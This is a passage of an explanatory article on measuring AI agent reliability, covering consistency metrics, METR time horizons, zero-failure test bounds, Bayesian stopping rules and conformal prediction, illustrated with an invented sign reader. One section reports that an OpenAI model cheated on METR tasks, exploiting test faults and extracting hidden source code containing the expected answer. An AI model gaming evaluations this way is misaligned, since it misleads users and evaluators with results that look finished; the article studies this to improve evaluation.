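Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. They excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

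Every agent attempted each task five times, with randomness set to the minimum if the model allowed it. The testers also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the record of the run for rule violations and judged how severe they were.

Reliability rose less than accuracy over about two years of releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent in every model, and agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but several did much worse on GAIA when a request was reworded. Calibration and safety improved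 noticeably in recent models. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund.

Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability and safety for almost all agents, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. It did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. An assessor who sees poor calibration should therefore check the labels before attributing the problem to the model.

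#### Doubts about the overall score

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Part of its slow rise may come from how it is constructed, because robustness averages three metrics, two of which are already near their maximum for most models. A loss of 0.3 in prompt robustness, which users would notice, lowers the overall score by only 0.3 ÷ 9, or about 0.03. An agent also scores lower for reaching the same result by different routes, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer. The low outcome consistency does not depend on this averaging, and it is stronger evidence than the overall score that accuracy and reliability have not risen together.

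Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. But their safety score still combines the frequency of breaches with their severity. It is 1 minus the share of tasks with a breach times the average severity of those breaches, where a low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that causes a high-severity breach in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that causes a low-severity breach in 4%. Few firms would consider one deleted database only as bad as four misfiled documents. Evaluators should therefore report compliance and harm separately and include a count of high-severity breaches.

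The study is also limited because it used one software set-up per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and included only 26 τ-bench tasks, so each task is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics and their weights involve subjective choices. They present the framework as a working measure, not as a substitute for the classical probability of failure. Estimating that probability would require an agreed definition of failure and a known mix of demands. Passing a threshold on these scores is therefore not evidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1 request in 1,000.

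Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. An agent capable enough never to fail would be perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from that limit.

### How the consistency formula works

An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. Its success probability p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so (2p − 1)² is always 1. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but if runs are independent, the second agent succeeds in all five runs of a task only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

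Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks, while another has an 80% chance of success on each try at any task. Consistency is valuable when nobody checks the results, because the first agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and stop assigning them. When checking takes little effort, the second agent may be more useful. Given three independent tries at a task, it has a 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, chance of succeeding at least once, while the first agent still succeeds on only 80% of tasks.

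An agent that fails every task every time also gets a consistency score of 1, which may explain why some models became more consistent on the harder GAIA questions. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. An agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81 however its failures are spread, while one with 50% accuracy can score 0. Consistency scores are therefore easiest to compare between agents of similar accuracy.

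Five runs per task also make an agent look more consistent than it is. Someone who tosses a fair coin five times never gets exactly half heads, so the measured p always lies some way from 0.5. In general, the expected score for a task after K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For p = 0.8 and K = 5, the score averages 0.36 + 0.128, or about 0.49. A coin-flipping agent would average 0.2 instead of 0. Testers can remove this bias by scoring each task as 1 − 4p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), using the measured p. Without the correction, a five-run score is not comparable with a twenty-run score.

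### Moving the bar for success

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run by itself.

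METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how testers calculate a model's 50% time horizon. They first estimate how long each task takes an expert. They then fit a curve to the model's results that gives the probability of success for each task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

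The choice of required success rate can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, which is one shape the curve can take. If its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 5 hours, then its 80% horizon is 75 minutes and its 99% horizon is only about 3 minutes. A 50% horizon of 5 hours therefore doesn't justify giving the model an afternoon's work without checking the result.

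Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. In a January post on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths (METR, 2026). The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. Otherwise, the best possible score might be 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

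Even the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if results on short tasks don't change. The 50% figure is also imprecise. The post gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

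A 50% success rate does not show how failures are distributed across tasks. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, its consistency on those tasks would be at least about 0.67, while a model that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.

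#### When the agent cheats

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on the definition of success. In June, METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Cheating means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

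| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs was not neutral, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is almost seven working weeks. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

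For someone deciding whether to delegate work, cheating has to count as failure. It is arguably worse than an honest failure, because the result looks finished and the user may not check it. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might care more about the other figures, although stealing an answer is poor evidence that the model could work it out. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

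By comparison, changing the tasks had a modest effect. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and most results stayed within the earlier intervals. Those intervals were wide, which made the check easy to pass, but the result suggests that a rule for scoring doubtful runs deserves as much care as the choice of test cases.

The sign reader's developers need such a rule before they see any results. Suppose two labellers disagree about whether a blurred sign shows 30 or 80, and the component read 80. The developers could count the reading as a dangerous failure, accept it, or drop the sign from the test. Dropping the sign leaves the 99% bound at about 0.00092, within the target, while counting the reading as a failure raises the bound to about 0.0013.

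## Bounding the failure rate from test results

The bounds of 0.00092 and 0.0013 come from a short calculation that uses only the number of demands in the test, the number of failures and the confidence level. Assessors used this calculation for safety-critical software long before anyone applied it to machine-learning components.

### A test without failures

Suppose a component fails on each demand independently with probability p. The probability that it completes n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, it has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 demands without a failure, so passing such a test is weak evidence that p is lower than 0.001. For 4,603 demands, the chance falls just below 1%.

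The 99% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have a probability of exactly 1%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, which gives p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or about 4.6/n

If the invented sign reader reads 5,000 signs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.00092 at 99% confidence. A component with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 1% chance of passing the same test. At 95% confidence, the bound after n failure-free demands is about 3/n, or 0.0006 here. Because the bound depends on the confidence level, developers should fix that level before the test. Halving the bound at the same confidence takes twice as many failure-free demands.

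Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe such a test, with the same target as the sign reader's, for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company had a simulator that could generate emergencies with the same statistical mix as real ones. The plan was to run 5,000 of them, although 4,603 would have been enough.

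The calculation assumes that the test demands resemble a random draw from real use, that the testers recognise every failure, and that each demand is a separate trial with the same probability of failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the last assumption for most software. In one of their examples, a program counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, so it works 65,535 times and is certain to fail the next time. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February runs for 35,040 hours from March 2016 without failing, then fails the next day. Industry standards also differ on whether to accept such estimates. An annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, lists 4,600 failure-free demands for a target failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 at 99% confidence, while the aircraft software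 standard DO-178C gives no credit for these estimates.

The counter example matters little for a sign reader that keeps nothing in memory between pictures. It matters more for an agent that stores notes between tasks, because an error in the notes can spoil many later tasks. The leap-year example applies to any component, because a test can miss conditions that occur only at certain times. For example, a test that runs from April to September includes no low winter sun.

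Repeated pictures of the same sign are a more common problem. If the 5,000 pictures showed only 500 different signs, ten times each, and the component always read all ten pictures of a sign the same way, the test would amount to only 500 demands. The bound would then be 0.0092, ten times as high.

### After a failure

If the sign reader fails once, the assessor finds the value of p at which the probability of seeing no more than one failure in the test is 1%. Littlewood and Wright calculate that demonstrating a target of 1 in 1,000 then takes 6,636 demands in total. A sign reader with one dangerous failure in 5,000 signs would therefore need to read 1,636 more signs without another dangerous failure.

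That assumes the developers don't change the component. In safety-critical work they usually have to repair the fault, and then someone must decide how long the next test should be. The people involved in the reactor test considered treating the repaired software as new and repeating the same test. This seems cautious because it doesn't count the software's successes before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test after each repair can be too lenient, because it ignores the earlier failures. A failure on the tenth demand suggests poor software, and removing one fault may leave many others. Repeating the test also makes a lucky pass more likely. A component with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 passes a 4,603-demand test about 1 time in 100. If its developers ran the test ten times, and their repairs left the failure probability unchanged, it would have almost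 a 10% chance of passing at least once.

Their alternative includes the earlier failure in later calculations. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a prior belief about p and updates it with the test results. If all values of p are equally likely under the prior, the required test lengths are exactly one demand shorter than the classical ones.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further failure-free demands required |
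|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Repeating the original test is therefore too lenient if the failure came before demand 2,033, and stricter than this rule requires if it came later. If testers run the demands in batches, such as all the rainy signs first, the position of a failure is uninformative, and they have to finish the whole test before applying the rule.

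Littlewood and Wright would prefer to replace the target itself. A bound on p does not directly give the chance of trouble over a period of use, so they suggest requiring a stated probability of no failure in the next m demands. With the same prior belief, that probability after n clean demands is

P(no failure in the next m demands) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After the sign reader has read 5,000 signs without a dangerous failure, the chance that it will read another 1,000 without one is about 83%. At 40 signs an hour, those 1,000 signs take 25 hours of driving. Many managers would find the 83% more sobering than "99% confident of fewer than 1 in 1,000", although both figures come from the same test. Under a requirement of this kind, a failure always makes the next test longer than the original, however late it occurs.

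None of these rules covers a repair that makes the component worse, as Littlewood and Wright admit. This risk is serious when retraining a neural network, so its developers could reasonably require the longer of the original test and the one in the table. They would also need new pictures, since a network trained on the old test signs will probably do well on them.

### When the test mix differs from real use

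Heavy rain accounted for 250 (5%) of the sign reader's 5,000 test signs. If driving logs show that it accounts for 20% of the signs that customers' cars pass, the pooled bound of 0.00092 applies to a different mix of weather from the one in real use. The developers can instead calculate a bound for each kind of weather and weight each bound by that weather's share of the signs the cars pass.

| Weather | Clean test signs | 99% bound | Share of real use | Bound × share |
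|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 250 | 0.018 | 20% | 0.0037 |
| Dry | 4,750 | 0.00097 | 80% | 0.0008 |
| Both | 5,000 | | 100% | 0.0044 |

The total is over four times the target, although the component made no dangerous error. Each of the two bounds has at most a 1% chance of being too low, so there is at most a 2% chance that either is, which guarantees only 98% confidence in the total. To guarantee 99%, the developers could use a 99.5% bound for each kind of weather, which raises the total to 0.0051.

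Adding the bounds is pessimistic, because it allows for very lucky runs in both the rain and the dry. A sharper calculation uses the probability of no failures in the whole test, (1 − p_rain)²⁵⁰ × (1 − p_dry)⁴⁷⁵⁰. Of the pairs of values that make this product 1%, the one with the highest failure rate in real use is p_rain ≈ 0.018 and p_dry = 0. The overall bound is then 0.2 × 0.018, or about 0.0037 at 99% confidence.

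By the same calculation, the fewest extra tests that would bring the bound just below 0.001 are about 670 more signs in heavy rain, with no dangerous failure. Any number of extra dry signs would leave the bound at 0.0037. This result depends on the share of rain in the logs. If rain made up 25% of real use, the bound after the extra rain tests would be 0.0012 and the component would miss its target.

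### Dividing the inputs more finely

Two kinds of weather are a crude division, since faded paint or a low sun can cause errors in either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same weighted sum to thousands of small regions, or cells. Dong and colleagues later extended their model. It works in five steps:

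1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells slightly narrower.
2. Estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell. The method, kernel density estimation, places a smooth bump over every recorded input and adds up the bumps. It needs no labels.
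3. Find the correct label for each cell. If the labelled examples in it agree, use their label. If they disagree, count the cell as certain to fail. If the cell is empty, take a majority vote of the classifier's own answers at random points inside it.
4. Test more random points in the cell and count the share that the classifier gets wrong. This is a robustness test that also checks whether the answers are correct.
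5. Multiply each cell's error share by its weight and add up the results. The uncertainty of the individual estimates gives an upper bound for the total.

This method applies each label to a whole cell, whereas a direct test needs a labelled example for every trial. Zhao and colleagues tried it on three two-class datasets of points in a square and on two image datasets.

| Data | Error on test set | Estimated probability of misclassification |
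|---|---|---|
| Points from a challenge set by Siemens | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 8.5% | 23% |

If a test set is a fair sample of real use, its error rate directly estimates the failure probability. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates for the three sets of points to the robustness of the networks, but that doesn't adequately explain an estimate almost ten times lower than the test error rate. The vote in step 3 is a likely cause. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote makes its wrong answer count as correct, and the cell is scored as having no errors. Zhao and colleagues accept that people would need to label regions of this kind.

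The upper bounds are also doubtful. For the Siemens points, the paper gives an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. That bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088. Either way, the formula treats the cells' weights as independent, which cannot be strictly true because they must add up to 1.

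#### Why the method struggles with pictures

The points lie in a square, so 250 divisions along each side give 62,500 cells, and a computer can examine them all. A CIFAR10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 dimensions. Even two divisions per dimension would give 2³⁰⁷² cells, a 925-digit number and far too many to examine.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used another neural network to compress each MNIST picture to 8 numbers and each CIFAR10 picture to 16. They divided each of these smaller spaces into cells and examined only the cells with the most weight, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. Each CIFAR10 cell took nearly 7 seconds. They did not calculate a variance for the pictures, so these estimates come without an upper bound.

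The estimate for CIFAR10 is almost three times the test error because the network often fails on slightly altered pictures. A camera may not produce such alterations. The model assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, but real pictures vary with lighting, weather and angle. Zhao and colleagues list this mismatch as an unsolved problem, along with estimating how often each kind of picture occurs.

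Cells made of named conditions, such as "heavy rain at dusk", are more practical for a sign reader. They are far too coarse for one label to cover a whole cell, so the developers have to label every test sign, but they can check the weights against driving logs.

### Estimating the chance of a new condition

However finely developers divide the conditions, the cars may meet one that is not on the list. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

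P(new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose we compare each photograph in a pile with all the others to see whether any of them shows the same kind of condition. None will if that kind occurs only once in the pile. The share of photographs without a match is therefore a good guide to how often the next photograph will show a new kind of condition.

Suppose the sign reader's developers sort a random sample of 5,000 logged signs by condition and find 15 kinds that occur only once. The estimated probability of an unforeseen condition is then 15/5,000, or 0.003. Because the inequality for known and unknown conditions counts every unforeseen condition as a dangerous failure, this term alone is three times the target. The figure is an estimate, not an upper bound, and its standard error is roughly (√15)/5,000, or 0.0008, and larger if many kinds occurred twice.

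The estimate assumes that the test signs are drawn independently from the same kind of driving as future signs. If a car passes six signs in one freak hailstorm, hail does not count as a kind seen once, even though the data include only one storm, so the estimate will be too low. Sampling one sign per journey reduces the problem.

The estimate also depends on how the reviewers define their categories. If they distinguish only wet from dry, no kind will occur just once, and they will estimate the chance of a new kind at 0. If they treat every photograph as its own kind, the estimate will be 1. They should write down the sorting rules before they look at the photographs, and put two photographs in different categories only if the difference between them could plausibly change a reading.

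Freezing the list and then sampling new signs gives a firmer result. If 4,603 new signs from real driving include no condition outside the list, the formula for a clean test puts the chance of a new condition below 0.001 at 99% confidence. The separate term is needed only for tests that developers assembled from a list. In a test drawn at random from real driving, rare conditions appear in their natural proportion, so the ordinary bound on dangerous failures already covers them.

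### How low a rate testing can demonstrate

A target of 1 in 1,000 is modest. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not absurd, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

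With no prior knowledge, a period without failures gives roughly even odds of another period as long. After 5,000 signs without a failure, the formula for the next m demands puts the chance of another 5,001 at 5,001/10,002, or one half. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Observing the first failure would therefore take, on average, over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

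Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing needed by much, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command-and-control system under test, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system gets one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. A sign reader gets inputs more often than that, but still far less often than a computer can test them. At 40 signs an hour, a target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours means one in 40 billion signs, and showing this with 99% confidence would take about 184 billion signs without a failure. A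 thousand computers, each reading ten signs a second, could finish in seven months. But nobody has 184 billion independent, correctly labelled pictures, and collecting them would take 4.6 billion hours of driving.

Adding a second or third component helps less if the components tend to fail on the same inputs. If two sign readers each failed on 1 sign in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail together on only 1 in a million. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to do the same. Independence is also hard to check at very low failure rates. Suppose that single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is 1,000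 times as often as independence implies, but a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

#### Twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, compared with 1 in 10 million for a reactor 20 years earlier. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but assessors then had to worry more about whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the outputs. The same worry applies to a sign reader tested on billions of computer-generated pictures.

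They also explained that the lowest failure probability an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the testing budget and what people know about similar systems. Other writers had commonly credited them with a fixed limit, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they had never proposed one and considered it absurd to expect the same limit for every system. If they were rewriting the 1993 paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, and express that confidence as a probability.

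### Using evidence from outside the test

The even-odds result holds for someone with no prior knowledge, but developers usually have some. Those who built the sign reader may have years of records from an earlier version, or good results from a neighbouring country. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a test, but the usual methods require a complete prior belief that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers can honestly supply one.

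The method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) requires much less from the engineer. She states one value and her confidence that the failure probability is no higher than that value. The method then fills in the rest of her belief in the most pessimistic way consistent with her statement.

Suppose she is 99% confident that the sign reader's failure probability is at most 0.0005. Before any test, the most pessimistic reading is a 99% chance that it is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the component always fails. The chance of failure on the next sign is then

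0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

This figure is too high to be useful, and almost all of it comes from her 1% of doubt. But a single correct reading rules out a component that always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case consistent with her statement is 0.00057, and after 5,000 it is barely above 0.0005. The engineer can use that figure in a calculation for the whole car, knowing that it is no lower than her beliefs imply.

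This figure is the chance that the next sign causes a failure, averaged over her beliefs. It is not a 99% bound, and a target with a confidence level is harder to meet. In the worst case, any belief she does not place at or below 0.0005 lies just above the target of 0.001. She could then be 99% sure of meeting the target after 5,000 clean signs only if she had been about 89% sure, before the test, that the failure probability was no higher than 0.0005. The classical calculation needs no prior belief to reach "99% confidence" because it describes how often the procedure errs, not how sure anyone should be about this component.

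The engineer can also never claim a failure rate below the 0.0005 she started with, however many more demands the system handles without failing, because the pessimistic reading assigns no probability to lower rates. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit for someone who gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. That is plausible for a short program that shuts down a reactor, particularly if engineers have verified parts of it mathematically, but hard to imagine for a network that reads photographs of dirty signs.

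As a reply to Littlewood and Strigini, conservative Bayesian inference works best for modest targets, where defensible prior evidence and a test of practical length can together support a claim. It cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours, must almost believe this before testing begins. A good track record does not justify that much belief. If an assessor knows only that a development method has succeeded in all eight of its past projects, Littlewood and Strigini would put its chance of success in the ninth at 90%.

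The engineers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, solved the problem by relaxing the requirement for the software that shut down the reactor. According to Bishop and colleagues, the original target was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler system without software could also shut down the reactor. The regulators accepted the new figure on evidence about how the software had been developed and analysed. Large-scale testing supported it only after the reactor had its licence.

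## Estimating the uncertainty of each prediction and checking the estimate

The bound of 0.00092 is an average over all the signs a car passes. It is the same for a clean sign at noon and a muddy one at dusk, so engineers can't use it to decide which readings the car should act on. For that, they need an uncertainty estimate for each reading and a way to check those estimates. Checking them is difficult because engineers can observe whether a reading was wrong, but not the probability that it would be.

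### The model's own probabilities

A classifier usually computes a number for every possible answer and rescales the numbers to add up to 1. For one sign, the invented sign reader might give 0.85 to "50", 0.10 to "60" and 0.05 to "80". Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) warn in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that such values are mostly not probabilities, although they look like them, and tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data.

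Developers can correct the scores with labelled examples that they kept out of training, known as a calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe three ways of doing this. *Binning* groups the readings by score and replaces every score in a group with the share of its readings that were right. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that never falls, so a higher score never ends up with a lower confidence. *Temperature scaling*, in the form they give, has only two adjustable numbers, β₀ and β₁:

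new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × log odds of the old score))

With β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 0.5, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A score of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) drops to 91%, and a score of 60% only to 55%. Fitting these two numbers takes little calibration data, but the method can't correct errors that don't follow this curve. Binning can correct almost any pattern of error if every bin contains enough examples.

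All three methods use only the score. If the sign reader gives both a dry sign and a wet one a score of 95%, their corrected confidence will also be the same, even if the component is wrong four times as often in the rain. Well-calibrated estimates can also be useless. A component that gets 98% of signs right and reports 98% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which signs it is more likely to misread.

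### Ensembles and dropout sampling

An ensemble averages the outputs of its separately trained networks. Suppose five networks give "80" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.05. The average is 0.60, and the spread shows that the networks disagree. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. During training, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers keep this random switching active when the network is in use, run the same picture perhaps 20 times, and treat the results as if they came from 20 networks. This takes less training time than an ensemble but makes each reading slower.

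Both methods assume that the networks disagree where they are likely to be wrong. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. On the artificial data of Jiménez and colleagues, for example, an ensemble largely agreed on a curve that was wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) points out that deep ensembles provide no probabilistic guarantee. Developers can and probably should recalibrate an ensemble's average as they would any other score.

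### Conformal prediction by hand

Conformal prediction does guarantee that its set of answers, such as "50 or 60", contains the right one in at least a chosen share of cases. That share is called the *coverage*. Most methods give one answer and then estimate how uncertain it is. In conformal prediction, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it, the user first fixes the confidence level and the method adjusts the prediction to suit.

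Suppose the sign reader's developers want 90% coverage and have 999 labelled signs that they did not use in training.

1. For each of the 999 signs, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct limit. A high score means that the right answer looked unlikely to the network.
2. They sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (999 + 1), the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.93.
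3. For a new sign, they list every limit that would score 0.93 or less, which means every limit with a probability of at least 0.07.

The sign with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 gets the set "50 or 60". The guarantee holds if the new sign comes from the same source as the 999, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In 900 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct limit.

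This argument holds however accurate the network is, so a poor network does not lower the coverage, although it gives longer sets. The argument requires the new sign and the calibration signs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Signs drawn independently from the same kind of driving are exchangeable.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) treats the extra 1 in the formula as a small correction for the finite size of the calibration set. The correction matters most when data are scarce. With eight signs and 90% coverage, the threshold would be the 9th smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every limit. Avoiding this requires at least 9 signs for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

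The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the scores have no ties, the coverage from one set of 999 follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point, so an unlucky set could give 88% coverage. With 99 signs, the standard deviation would be 3 points. Developers who want to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th.

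In the example, if the car drives by the lowest limit in each set, it adopts too high a limit only when the set omits the correct one. Coverage of 99.9% would therefore keep dangerous failures to 1 in 1,000 on average. With 5,000 calibration signs, the threshold for that coverage is the 4,996th smallest score. But the target also requires 99% confidence, so the developers have to use the largest of all 5,000 scores. The chance that 5,000 signs would include none of the worst 1 in 1,000 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, which is below the 1% allowed. With the second-largest score, the corresponding chance is 4%, which is too high. Conformal prediction thus needs about as many signs as a test without failures. It may also produce sets so large that the car drives needlessly slowly, at 30.

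### What 90% coverage can hide

Suppose 90% of the signs are seen by day and 10% at night. Coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night gives

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The guarantee holds even though the sets miss the correct limit on more than half the signs at night. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none under 25, provided they were right often enough for older patients.

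Developers can fix this for groups they name in advance by calculating a separate threshold for each. About 100 of the 999 calibration signs would be night signs, and the night threshold would be the 91st smallest of their scores. Developers can also group the signs by the correct limit. To decide whether "30" belongs in a set, they would compare its score only with the scores of calibration signs that showed 30. This is worth doing if 30 signs are rare, because a component could miss most of them and still have high overall coverage.

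Such guarantees are stronger but require much more data, as *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes, because every group needs its own calibration set. Ten kinds of weather, three kinds of light and four kinds of road make 120 groups, so a set of 999 signs provides an average of about eight per group, one fewer than the minimum needed for a 90% threshold.

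### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

A driver would like the 90% to hold for the sign in front of her, not just for night signs as a group. Barber and colleagues call this *conditional* coverage, and they call coverage that holds on average *marginal*. They restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that any method guaranteeing conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data gives prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. The only exceptions are inputs that can recur exactly, which photographs practically never do.

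Angelopoulos and colleagues prove an equivalent statement for a list of possible answers. For every input, each answer must have at least a 90% probability of being in the set. If there are ten possible speed limits, the sets contain at least nine of them on average. A method would do as well if it ignored the picture and listed all ten limits with 90% probability and none otherwise.

The proof compares the real world with a second world that is the same, except that with a tiny probability ε the camera produces one particular picture and the correct answer is a particular limit, say 120. In the second world, the correct answer for this exact picture is always 120, so the method must include 120 in its set for the picture at least 90% of the time. But the n signs that the method learns from differ between the two worlds with a probability of at most nε, so the method must also include 120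 at least 90% − nε of the time in the real world. Since ε can be as small as we like, this lower bound becomes 90%. The same argument works for every other limit and picture.

One could rule out the second world by assuming that similar pictures usually have similar answers. Statisticians who make this smoothness assumption can approach conditional coverage as the data grow. The assumption is questionable for road signs, because only a few dark pixels separate a distant 30 from a distant 80.

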